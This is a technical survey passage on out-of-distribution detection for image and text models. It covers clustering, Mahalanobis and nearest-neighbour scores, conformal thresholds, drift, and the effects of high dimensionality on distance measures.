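In 2021, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal published SSD, a detector that uses no labels either to learn features or to score images. It learns features contrastively, groups the training images into clusters with k-means, and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest cluster. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, Cohen and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.6% for SSD, while Chen and colleagues report 90.6%. SSD worked best with one cluster, even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

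Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, investigated why. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, with SupCon and as ordinary classifiers, then measured how well the ten classes separated in each set of features. If a is the distance between members of one class and b is the distance to the closest other class, their measure is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

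A value near 1 means that the class stands well apart, and a value near 0 means that it overlaps a neighbour.

With SupCon, class separation rose quickly during training and ended highest. The ordinary classifier also produced fairly distinct classes. With SimCLR, separation hardly improved after an early stage, and the classes still overlapped when training ended. Cats and dogs were the hardest to separate under all three kinds of training. K-means with ten clusters on the SupCon features produced clusters in which about 90% of the images belonged to the same class, so the clusters nearly matched the labels, although k-means did not use them.

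This largely explains SSD's result. If the classes overlap, clustering divides a continuous cloud of points, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude that this is unnecessary with SimCLR. But a single cluster worked well only with the Mahalanobis distance. When they scored images by cosine similarity to the cluster's mean, performance dropped with one cluster and improved as they added more. The mean of the whole dataset represents its individual members poorly, and cosine similarity ignores the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance uses.

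The amount of data per cluster may matter too. With 2,048 features, a covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. All 50,000 training images can be used to estimate them if there is a single cluster, but ten clusters have only about 5,000 images each. Each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 has 500 images, fewer than the 2,049 needed for an invertible matrix. This could help explain why cosine similarity always beat the Mahalanobis distance when the clusters were the true classes.

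No combination of training method, clustering and distance was best in every test. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set, SimCLR with one cluster and the Mahalanobis distance did best. With the datasets swapped, an ordinary classifier with one cluster per class and cosine similarity did best. With the smaller ResNet-18, scores were lower overall and SimCLR outperformed features trained with labels. Giving each cluster its own threshold usually didn't help, even though the clusters differed in radius. An engineer without OOD examples therefore can't reliably tell in advance which combination to use.

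Another approach is to separate the classes during training. Chen and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 with the standard contrastive loss, then added a second loss that pulls images towards others in the same k-means cluster. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 90.5% to 91.2%, and against house numbers from 97.5% to 98.0%. The gains are small, possibly because the two losses partly conflict. The contrastive loss pushes two photographs of cats apart, while the clustering loss pulls them together.

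### Clusters as stand-in labels

Cohen and colleagues used clusters for training the network rather than for scoring inputs. If label-trained features separate classes better, but nobody has labelled the data, cluster numbers can take the place of labels. Their method has three stages:

1. Cluster the training images with SCAN, an algorithm that starts from SimCLR features and trains a classifier to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours. SCAN also keeps the clusters about equal in size.
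2. Take a network that somebody has already trained on a large image collection, and train it briefly to predict each image's cluster number.
3. Score a new image by its distance from the nearest training image in the adjusted features.

On CIFAR-10, 88.3% of SCAN's cluster assignments matched the true classes. Adjusting a large pretrained network, ResNet-152, with these assignments raised its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 86.5% to 93.3%. Using k-means clusters instead raised it only to 87.3%, so the method depends on good clusters.

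The number of clusters mattered much less than it does for the small-cluster rule. In a test with photographs from 30 ImageNet classes as training data and birds as foreign inputs, the AUROC was 98.9% with 30 clusters and 99.1% with ten, against 93.8% without the adjustment. This makes sense because the clusters only need to help the network learn some useful distinctions, and no longer determine whether an input is foreign.

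Even so, true labels work better. With a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the method scored 96.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. A similar method by Fort and colleagues, which uses true labels, scored 98.4%. The label-free version therefore ranks about twice as many pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order.

"Without class labels" here means only that nobody labelled the ID training images for the detector. The ResNet-152 had already learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, many of which show the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues also tested a version that learned from CIFAR-10 alone, without any labels. It used SCAN's own features and nearest-neighbour distance, and reached an AUROC of 90.2%, about the same as SSD's.

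Training for too long can erase what the network learned before. Since nobody can pick the best stopping point without OOD examples, the researchers averaged the network's weights over five rounds of training. The individual rounds scored between 88.9% and 92.9%, and the network with averaged weights scored 93.3%. A harder problem is that SCAN relies on clusters being roughly equal in size. The researchers warn that performance may drop on uneven datasets, such as one with a few common road signs and many rare ones.

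### Nearest neighbours on ImageNet

The most influential test of kNN distance on learned features used labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and scored each new image by its distance to its 1,000th nearest training image. The out-of-distribution images came from four collections, one each of plants and animals, scenes, places, and textures, with no classes that overlap ImageNet's. The table averages the results over all four.

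| Training of the features | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Mahalanobis distance | 87.43% | 55.47% |
| Ordinary classifier | kNN distance | 54.68% | 84.37% |
| SupCon | Mahalanobis distance (SSD+) | 63.24% | 80.09% |
| SupCon | kNN distance (KNN+) | 38.47% | 90.91% |

The paper's summary states that its method reduces FPR95 by 24.77% compared with SSD+. The drop is actually 24.77 percentage points, from 63.24% to 38.47%, which means the method accepts 39% fewer foreign images.

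Unlike the label-free SSD detector, which did best with one cluster, SSD+ uses SupCon features and fits a separate Gaussian to each labelled class. Both methods in the comparison therefore used ImageNet's labels to train the features, and SSD+ used them again for scoring. On these features, kNN distance worked better than class-wise Mahalanobis distance, but the comparison doesn't show how well either would work on features learned without labels.

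Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, which they expect to fit worse as the number of classes grows. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the gap between the two methods was only 5.45 points. The averages also combine very different results on individual foreign datasets. On features from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places, while kNN distance accepted 28% and 48%.

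The kNN detector worked only after the researchers rescaled every feature vector to length 1. Without this step, its FPR95 on ImageNet was about 99%, worse than the 95% that random scores would give. This happened because the network tends to produce longer vectors for ID images than for OOD ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

For example, suppose an ID vector of length 10 and an OOD vector of length 5 each have a k-th neighbour of length 10. The ID vector is at 60° to its neighbour, and the distance between them is 10. The OOD vector is at 70° to its neighbour, but the distance is about 9.5. After rescaling all the vectors to unit length, the distances are 1.00 for the ID vector and 1.15 for the OOD vector, so the OOD input is now correctly the farther from its neighbour.

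Rescaling a feature vector discards its length, but a short vector is some evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. Chen and colleagues keep this evidence in the scores they use by multiplying cosine similarity by the vector's length.

Storage was less of a problem than the size of ImageNet suggests. With a random 1% of the training images and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. This is consistent with the density estimate k/(nV), since k and n shrank by the same factor. But ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of images in each class, so the test doesn't show whether a small sample works as well for rare groups.

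LOF did surprisingly badly on the SupCon features for CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 40.06% compared with 11.07% for kNN distance. This may be because SupCon leaves few differences in density between groups for LOF to correct, although the choice of settings could also have contributed.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a kNN detector can match the best possible detector, given accurate estimates. Their proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID inputs have low density. Li and colleagues' argument about q(x) implies that no one can verify this from ID data alone. Learned features may make the assumption more accurate by moving OOD inputs away from ID ones, but they can't guarantee it. In the ImageNet test, even the best of the four combinations accepted 59% of the photographs of places as ID.

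### Soft clusters for text

For text, the same approach starts with an encoder that turns a sentence or document into a feature vector. kNN stores a vector for every training document. To avoid this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression* (Gulati, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses NNK-Means, which replaces the training set with a smaller number of centres. Unlike k-means, NNK-Means represents each input by several nearby centres.

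To score an input, the method looks for non-negative weights that bring a weighted sum of those centres as close to the input as possible. The OOD score is based on the remaining error. The method measures closeness with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The simplest kernel gives ordinary distances.

Suppose the centres are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.7) are both about 0.7 from the nearest centre, so k-means scores them almost equally. A non-negative combination of the centres, half of each, gives exactly (0.5, 0.5), so the error for that input is zero. The closest such combination to (1, −0.7) is (1, 0), so its error is 0.7. The method can therefore accept inputs between centres without needing another centre there, but it could also accept an out-of-distribution input that falls in a gap between two groups.

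The researchers tested it on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts on 20 topics, and on two sets of requests to automated assistants, Banking77 and CLINC150. For 20 Newsgroups and Banking77, they trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes and treated the rest as OOD. The encoder was Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents whole sentences. For the main tests, they first trained it further with the ID class labels. A separate test on 20 Newsgroups used the encoder without this further training.

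| Encoder | Share of topics in training | kNN | k-means | NNK-Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further with labels | 25% | 78.5% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Trained further with labels | 50% | 81.4% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Trained further with labels | 75% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Off the shelf | 25% | 71.8% | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| Off the shelf | 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| Off the shelf | 75% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 69.5% |

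The numbers are AUROCs. On the label-trained features, the three scores perform within about a point of each other, and ordinary k-means does best twice. NNK-Means has a clear advantage only on the off-the-shelf features, where it beats kNN by two to four points. Training the encoder with labels matters more than the choice of score, adding about 4 to 16 points.

The savings over kNN are larger. On CLINC150, NNK-Means stored 2,000 centres instead of 15,000 training vectors, which is 87% less storage. It scored the test set in 0.60 seconds, while kNN took 7.01. A variant that removes rarely used centres needed fewer than 100 on one version of 20 Newsgroups, with about the same AUROC. These savings come mostly from storing centres instead of training vectors, which k-means also does. On the same CLINC150 test, k-means took 0.72 seconds, and its AUROC of 97.9% was slightly below the 98.2% of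 NNK-Means.

The comparison may also favour the clustering methods. Gulati and colleagues chose the number of centres by AUROC on a validation set that contained OOD classes, but fixed k at 1 for kNN.

Reading the posts explains some of the errors on 20 Newsgroups. When the for-sale group was among the training topics, a genuine for-sale post offering beekeeping equipment had an error of 0.44. A post from a medical group, which was outside the training topics, had an error of only 0.20 because it was also an advertisement, for second-hand circuit boards used to record brain and heart signals. The features evidently reflect a post's purpose quite strongly.

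### Results from 2025 and 2026

Simple distances on learned features no longer give the best results on the usual image benchmarks. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with newer methods that train the network to pull each image's features towards the prototypes of its class. A prototype is a vector that represents part of a class, much like a cluster centre.

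The PID method changes the number of prototypes during training. It splits a prototype in two, along the direction in which its assigned images vary most, when those images are more than twice as spread out as is usual for their class. Later, it removes prototypes that are too close to another class relative to their distance from other prototypes of their own class. In one run on CIFAR-100, the number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168. PID uses class labels throughout, because each prototype must be assigned to a class. After training, it scores new images by Mahalanobis distance.

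The next table gives results for networks trained on labelled CIFAR-100 images. The first two columns of figures are averages over five other datasets, including house numbers and textures, that mostly look quite different from CIFAR-100. The last column uses CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much like the training data. PALM is an earlier method that uses a fixed number of prototypes per class.

| Method | FPR95, five datasets | AUROC, five datasets | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
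|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83.57% | 74.62% | 76.30% |
| SSD+ | 67.16% | 85.91% | 73.70% |
| kNN distance on SupCon features | 60.22% | 86.14% | 75.91% |
| PALM | 33.41% | 92.47% | 70.21% |
| PID | 25.27% | 93.93% | 67.71% |

PID's FPR95 on the five datasets is less than half that of kNN distance. Peng and colleagues report a 24.36% reduction compared with PALM. That figure is relative, and the absolute reduction is 8.14 percentage points.

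On CIFAR-10, the order is almost reversed. PID does worst, and the old baseline of flagging images whose highest class probability is low does best. One possible reason is that pulling each class tightly around its prototypes also pulls in out-of-distribution images that resemble the class, such as CIFAR-10 trucks that look like the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

PID still has the best average AUROC across four near-OOD tests that include CIFAR-10, but its lead comes from one dataset of shrunken ImageNet photographs, on which PID scores 96.00% and kNN distance scores 84.91%. Careless shrinking can leave visible traces in an image, so researchers later made more carefully shrunken versions of such datasets. On the careful version of the ImageNet dataset, PID scores 80.44% and kNN distance scores 79.95%.

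PID also depends heavily on its settings. Its FPR95 on the five datasets is 25.27% when the limit for splitting a prototype is 2.0 times the usual spread, but rises to 36.70% at 1.9 times and 38.56% at 2.1 times, both worse than PALM's.

Distance may not predict when a classifier will fail, even if it scores well on detection benchmarks. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They applied kNN distance to the networks' features, with a threshold intended to flag about 1% of inputs like the training data. In the four networks they examined closely, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of the same kind of simulated images without the added noise, which the networks still classified accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32%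 of real radar images taken from similar angles, on which the networks made more mistakes.

The detector correctly flagged the noise-free images, because they come from a different distribution. But rejecting every input with a large distance would have excluded many that the network could handle.

These recent tests used fairly small networks trained for one task, so their rankings may not apply to features from large pretrained models. Sun and colleagues had earlier tested a pretrained vision transformer that they trained further on ImageNet's labels. Averaged over the same four foreign collections, FPR95 was 38% for kNN distance and 63% for the Mahalanobis distance, both almost the same as with the ResNet-50 and SupCon.

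CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and its image features can be used without labelling the detector's own training data. Cohen and colleagues took photographs from 30 ImageNet classes as ID data and measured nearest-neighbour distance on CLIP's features, with no further training. The AUROC was 96.7% against photographs of places and 93.8% against birds, compared with 78.3% and 90.5% for a contrastive detector that learned only from the ID photographs. Against dogs, the contrastive detector did better, with 97.1% to CLIP's 94.2%. Broad pretraining helped most when the OOD images were scenes rather than single objects, but these comparisons predate current image and language models, so they don't show which score works best with those models' features.

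## The threshold: turning a score into an alarm

Most of these comparisons use AUROC, which needs no threshold, but a working detector needs one to decide whether each input should raise an alarm. An engineer can set the threshold using in-distribution (ID) data alone. The usual way is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, score ID examples that weren't used to build the detector, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. About 5% of new ID inputs should then score above it.

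The examples used to set the threshold have to be new to the detector, because it scores the data it was fitted to lower than new data from the same distribution. In a kNN detector, every training input is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Leaving each input out of its own search fixes that. A fitted Gaussian has a subtler version of the problem, because its mean and covariance follow the chance variation in the training inputs. Suppose a Gaussian is fitted to 300 inputs with 100 features, and the data are Gaussian. The squared Mahalanobis distance then averages about 100 for the training inputs and 152 for new ID inputs. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, about 119, would flag roughly 90% of new ID inputs.

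### Conformal p-values

A more exact version of the percentile rule replaces the score with a conformal p-value. Score n held-out ID examples, called the calibration set, to get s₁, …, sₙ. For a new input x with score s(x),

p(x) = (1 + the number of sᵢ that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p(x) is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. With 99 calibration examples, an input that scores higher than all of them gets 1/100 = 0.01, the smallest possible value. If four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.05.

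Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023) studied these p-values in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. If the new input is ID and exchangeable with the 99 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

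This argument doesn't depend on how the detector computes its scores, so it holds even for a useless detector. One that assigned scores at random would flag 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate, not the share of OOD inputs caught. For example, the Mahalanobis detector that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 features caught most house numbers but missed most photographs of places at the same threshold.

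The scoring rule must also stay fixed once calibration begins. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that several detectors in the PyOD library break this condition because they don't score new inputs with a fixed function after training. Rerunning DBSCAN with each new input added would also break it.

With fewer than 19 calibration examples, no p-value can be as low as 0.05, so a detector with a 5% limit never raises an alarm. The twelve-point example is too small even if all twelve values are used for calibration, since the lowest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.077. Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data by fitting the detector several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data, and scoring each part with the detector fitted without it. However, as Hennhöfer and colleagues point out, its guarantee is not equivalent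 to the exact guarantee that a separate calibration set provides.

The other problem is that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, while a deployed detector uses only one. For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate from any one set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples and α = 5%, the rate lies between about 2% and 9% for nine sets in ten. With 1,599 examples, the range narrows to between 4.1% and 5.9%. Bates and colleagues also developed corrected p-values that hold for the particular set with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The correction makes the detector raise fewer alarms, so it catches fewer OOD inputs.

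### When most alarms are false

As with the network attacks, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate, and the share of false alarms grows as OOD inputs become rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%, meaning it misses 20% of OOD inputs when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. At that threshold, it catches 80 OOD inputs and raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 ID inputs. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms, about 1.6%, are correct.

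Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more OOD inputs undetected. If ID and OOD scores both follow Gaussians with the same spread, an FPR95 of 20% corresponds to an AUROC of about 96%, which would be a good result on many benchmarks.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 80 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 999 | 56 | 5.3% |
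| 0.1% | 100 | 27 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 11 | 52% |

By the time half of the alarms are correct, the detector misses 89 of the 100 OOD inputs.

An engineer who checks inputs in batches, as in an audit, can set a limit α on the false discovery rate (the share of alarms that are false) instead of the false-alarm rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m)·α, and flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values. The p-values depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set, but *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that this dependence is positive and that exact control of the false discovery rate is therefore possible.

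The procedure needs strong evidence when OOD inputs are rare. To flag even five of 100,000 inputs with α = 10%, it needs five p-values of at most 0.000005, which requires at least 199,999 calibration examples. Hennhöfer and colleagues report a more favourable case on Shuttle, a standard dataset for testing anomaly detectors. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 20%, the detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. But at these settings the procedure can't flag anything unless it flags at least 0.5% of the inputs, so the anomalies must have been several times as common as the one in a thousand assumed here.

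How often false alarms occur also depends on how fast inputs arrive. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for an attack detector and notes that this means roughly one false alarm every three hours when data arrives every ten seconds. At the same false-alarm rate, a car that checked ten images a second would raise one every 100 seconds on average.

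### One threshold or one per cluster

A single threshold applies the same cutoff to every part of the training data, even if some groups are much more spread out than others. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured this spread on SupCon features, defining a cluster's radius as the cosine distance from its centre within which 95% of its training examples fall. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest, both for the true classes and for clusters found by k-means.

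In the twelve-point example, giving each group its own threshold changes the decision on 11.0. The detector scores each input by its distance from the nearest of the three centres. Here each threshold is the largest distance in the training data it covers, although a real detector would need held-out data. A single threshold must be 2 to accept the whole loose group, so it also accepts 11.0, which is 0.8 from the centre of the tight group. With separate thresholds, the tight group's limit is 0.2, so the detector flags 11.0. Both versions flag 5.5 and accept 20.1.

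On real features, giving each cluster its own threshold did not help. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues approximated this by ranking each distance among the distances of the cluster's own members. In most cases, the AUROC was slightly lower than when they ranked it among the distances of all clusters together. They suggest that the clusters overlap so much that a single threshold is good enough.

AUROC doesn't measure how evenly false alarms are spread across clusters. If a loose and a tight cluster are equally common, a single threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate might reject 10% of the loose cluster and none of the tight one. A separate threshold for each cluster would reject about 5% of each, which may matter if the loose cluster consists of something such as warning signs photographed in bad weather.

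Setting a separate threshold for each cluster requires calibration examples from every cluster. If an engineer divides 1,591 photographs evenly among 43 classes of road sign, each class gets 37. The conformal threshold for α = 5% is then the highest of the 37 scores, so one odd photograph can determine it. The false-alarm rate averages 2.6%, but for one class in ten it falls outside the range from 0.1% to 7.8%. A class with fewer than 19 photographs gets no alarms at all, so every foreign sign that lands nearest to it goes undetected. An engineer can reduce this problem by dividing each distance by its cluster's radius and using one threshold for all clusters. This requires estimating only one number per cluster, but the guarantee then covers the average false-alarm rate over all clusters, not the rate in each one.

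### What drift does to a fixed threshold

The threshold is fixed at calibration, but the inputs may change afterwards. Suppose ID scores follow a Gaussian, and dirt slowly building up on the camera lens raises all of them. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate produces 13% once the average has risen by half a standard deviation, and 26% after a full one. Drift can also lower the scores, for example if a software update removes noise from the images. False alarms then become rarer, so users have no reason to complain, but the detector may also accept more out-of-distribution inputs.

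*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) says that such shifts can come from the environment, the behaviour of operators and ageing hardware, and warns that detection rates estimated from old calibration data become wrong without recalibration. The effect can be large when the change is sudden. In radar experiments by Rainey and colleagues, a kNN threshold set for 1% false alarms flagged 1.0% to 1.7% of new images like the training data. When the radar viewed the targets from about 30° above the horizon instead of about 15°, it flagged 82% to 96% of real images using the nearest neighbour alone. Here too, the alarm rate was a poor guide to accuracy, since the network with the most alarms on these images also had the highest accuracy on them, 81%.

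Before an engineer recalibrates the threshold on recent inputs, somebody has to check which of them are ID, because they have no labels. Suppose 10% of the recent inputs are foreign, and the engineer skips this check and resets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of them. Even a detector that ranked every foreign input above every ID one would then miss half of the foreign inputs.

If the engineer knows the shift is harmless, the old calibration examples can still be useful. Weighted conformal methods weight each example by how much more or less common inputs like it have become. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration images show daylight and 10 show night, but the car now drives equally often in both. Each night image gets a weight of 5 and each daylight image a weight of 0.56. The usual formula for effective sample size gives about 36, so the weighted set is worth only about 36 equally weighted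 images. Weighting could not correct for the shift if the calibration set had no night images.

Drift is also easier to detect when evidence accumulates over many inputs. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a conformal martingale, a method that resembles a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by εp^(ε−1) after each input, where p is the input's p-value and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three inputs in a row at 0.01 raise the stake from 1 to 125. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. But this limit requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set doesn't ensure. The alarm also doesn't show what has changed or whether the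 change is harmful.

Exchangeability can fail without any drift, because readings taken close together tend to be alike. A thousand video frames from one drive give much less information about ordinary driving than a thousand frames from different drives. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) identifies exchangeability as the obstacle for its sensor data. It cites a proof by Oliveira and colleagues that calibration on held-out data still works for many non-exchangeable processes, with a weaker guarantee.

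### Stating target rates in a safety requirement

Hodge and colleagues recommend that a safety requirement set a numerical target, such as a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, rather than just ask for "a robust OOD detector". With ID as the positive class, the European car's detector might be required to accept at least 99% of domestic signs and at most 20% of foreign ones. The requirement could also limit false alarms per hour of driving and specify what the car does after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues note that slow changes, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot, can make it necessary to retrain the detector and revise the safety case, so the requirement should specify when to repeat the test.

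Confirming a lower error rate takes more test inputs. An engineer who sees no errors on m independent inputs can be 95% confident that the detector's error rate is below r if (1 − r)^m is at most 0.05. Showing that the detector flags at most 1% of domestic signs takes at least 299 domestic signs, and showing that it flags at most 0.1% takes at least 2,995. Photographs of the same sign don't count as independent. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) makes similar calculations for anomaly thresholds set from few examples, but counts whole categories.

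By the same formula, a test in which the detector caught all 14 of 14 foreign signs would show that it accepts at most 20% of foreign signs. But those 14 would have to be a random sample of the foreign signs the car will meet, and an engineer with only ID data cannot draw such a sample. A test on Chinese signs can support a requirement only about Chinese signs.

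## Why many dimensions make remoteness hard to measure

The twelve-point example has one number per input, while the feature vectors in most image experiments have between 512 and 2,048. Distances behave differently in so many dimensions, and people often blame all the resulting problems on "the curse of dimensionality". Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, object that this name lumps separate problems together. Four effects matter for OOD detectors: distances become more alike, irrelevant features hide relevant ones, estimates need far more data, and a few training inputs become near neighbours of very many others.

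### Distances become more alike

Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian, so the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With two features, the distance between two random inputs averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are many times closer than others. With 1,000 features, the average is 44.7 and the standard deviation is 1.0. The spread hardly changes, but the average is 25 times as large, so in relative terms all pairs are about equally far apart.

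Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, prove a general version. Take a fixed number of training inputs, drawn independently from one distribution, and a new input chosen independently of them. Let D be its distance to a random training input, and D_min and D_max its distances to the nearest and farthest. If, for some constant p > 0,

Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0

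as the number of features d grows, then for every ε > 0

P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε)·D_min) → 1

In other words, the farthest training input ends up barely farther away than the nearest. For the standard Gaussian with p = 2, the ratio in the condition is 2/d, which falls to 0 as d grows, so the theorem applies. Beyer and colleagues give an example that meets the condition even though every feature is correlated with every other. But if all the features are copies of one Gaussian feature, the data lie on a line, the ratio stays at 2 however many copies there are, and the theorem doesn't apply.

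The theorem doesn't give a rate for this, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million evenly spread points. With one feature, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten features, that ratio was about a million times smaller, and with 20 it was only 4. Real data kept more contrast between near and far points. In a collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours, only 15% of searches had at least half the images within three times the distance to the nearest one.

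The theorem is a smaller problem for detection than for finding the nearest training input. A detector only has to tell whether a distance is larger than usual for ID inputs, and if those distances barely vary, a small excess stands out. In the Gaussian with 1,000 features, the distance from the mean is about 31.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so an input at 36 is only 14% farther out than usual but more than six standard deviations above the average. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in the tutorial *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, likewise conclude that concentration in itself isn't the main problem.

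It does cause trouble for methods with a radius chosen by hand. On 10,000 inputs from this Gaussian, DBSCAN would label almost every input as noise with a radius of 40, and put almost every input in one cluster with a radius of 50. A threshold set at a percentile of held-out scores avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank.

### Irrelevant features hide relevant ones

Suppose a foreign input differs from the Gaussian data in only one feature, which is shifted by 5. The shift is obvious from that feature alone. But the squared distance from the mean adds up all d features, so for ordinary inputs it has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The shift raises the expected squared distance by 25 for any d, while the chance variation from the other features grows with d.

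| Features | Standard deviation of the squared distance | Rise in standard deviations | Foreign inputs flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 12.5 | over 99% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 | about 95% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.8 | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 0.56 | about 14% |

The calculation uses the true mean and covariance, so the difficulty doesn't come from estimation error. After rescaling, the Mahalanobis distance weights all 1,000 directions equally, and 999 of them contain only noise.

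Extra features help if the foreign input differs in them too. A shift of 0.5 in every feature raises the squared distance by 0.25 standard deviations with two features and by 5.6 with 1,000. Zimek and colleagues tested LOF on 100,000 points with 100 Gaussian features. They added an outlier that was two standard deviations from the mean in some features and ordinary in the rest, then varied how many features were of each kind. They conclude that features in which an outlier deviates make it more pronounced, while irrelevant ones can mask it. In the same set-up, the outlier's squared distance from the mean is about 2.1 standard deviations above the average if it deviates in ten features, and 21 if it deviates in all 100.

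The share of features that separate out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones matters more than the total number of features, but an engineer with only in-distribution data can't measure that share.

### Estimates need more data

In practice, the detector also has to estimate the density or covariance, which gets harder as features are added. For a smooth density and the best bandwidth, the mean squared error of a kernel estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)). Ignoring constants, matching the accuracy of 100 inputs with one feature takes:

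| Features | Training inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 5 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 400,000 |
| 20 | 4 billion |

Histograms have the same problem. With ten intervals per feature, a histogram has 100 cells for two features but 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 features. Almost every cell is empty, so a new ID input will nearly always land in an empty one, just as a foreign input does.

Fitting a single Gaussian takes much less data, but still a lot. With 768 features, the length of the vectors in a common size of vision transformer, the covariance matrix has 768 × 769/2 = 295,296 free entries. The Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by the estimated variance in each direction, so errors in these entries don't simply average out. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 1,000 training inputs. By a standard result on random matrices, the estimated variances will range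 from about 0.015 to 3.5. The detector will multiply squared deviations by about 65 in one direction and by 0.28 in another, although the two directions are equally informative. With 10,000 inputs, the estimated variances range only from 0.52 to 1.63.

### Hubs

Nearest-neighbour methods don't estimate a covariance, but some points can appear in their neighbour lists far more often than others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) count how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always k, and with few features most points stay fairly near it. With many features, a few points, called hubs, appear on very many lists, while others, called antihubs, appear on hardly any.

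They measured this by the skewness of the counts, which is 0 if the counts are symmetrical around the average and grows as a long tail of very popular points develops. With 10,000 random points and k = 5, the results for Euclidean distance were:

| Features | Evenly spread data | Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

In Gaussian data, hubs tend to be the points closest to the mean. The squared distance from a training input x to a random other input averages ‖x − μ‖² + d, so inputs near the mean are closer to other inputs on average. This hardly matters with two features, because an input at the edge of the data has other edge inputs close by. With 1,000 features, an edge input has no training inputs close to it, so being slightly nearer the mean is enough to put the same few inputs on many nearest-neighbor lists.

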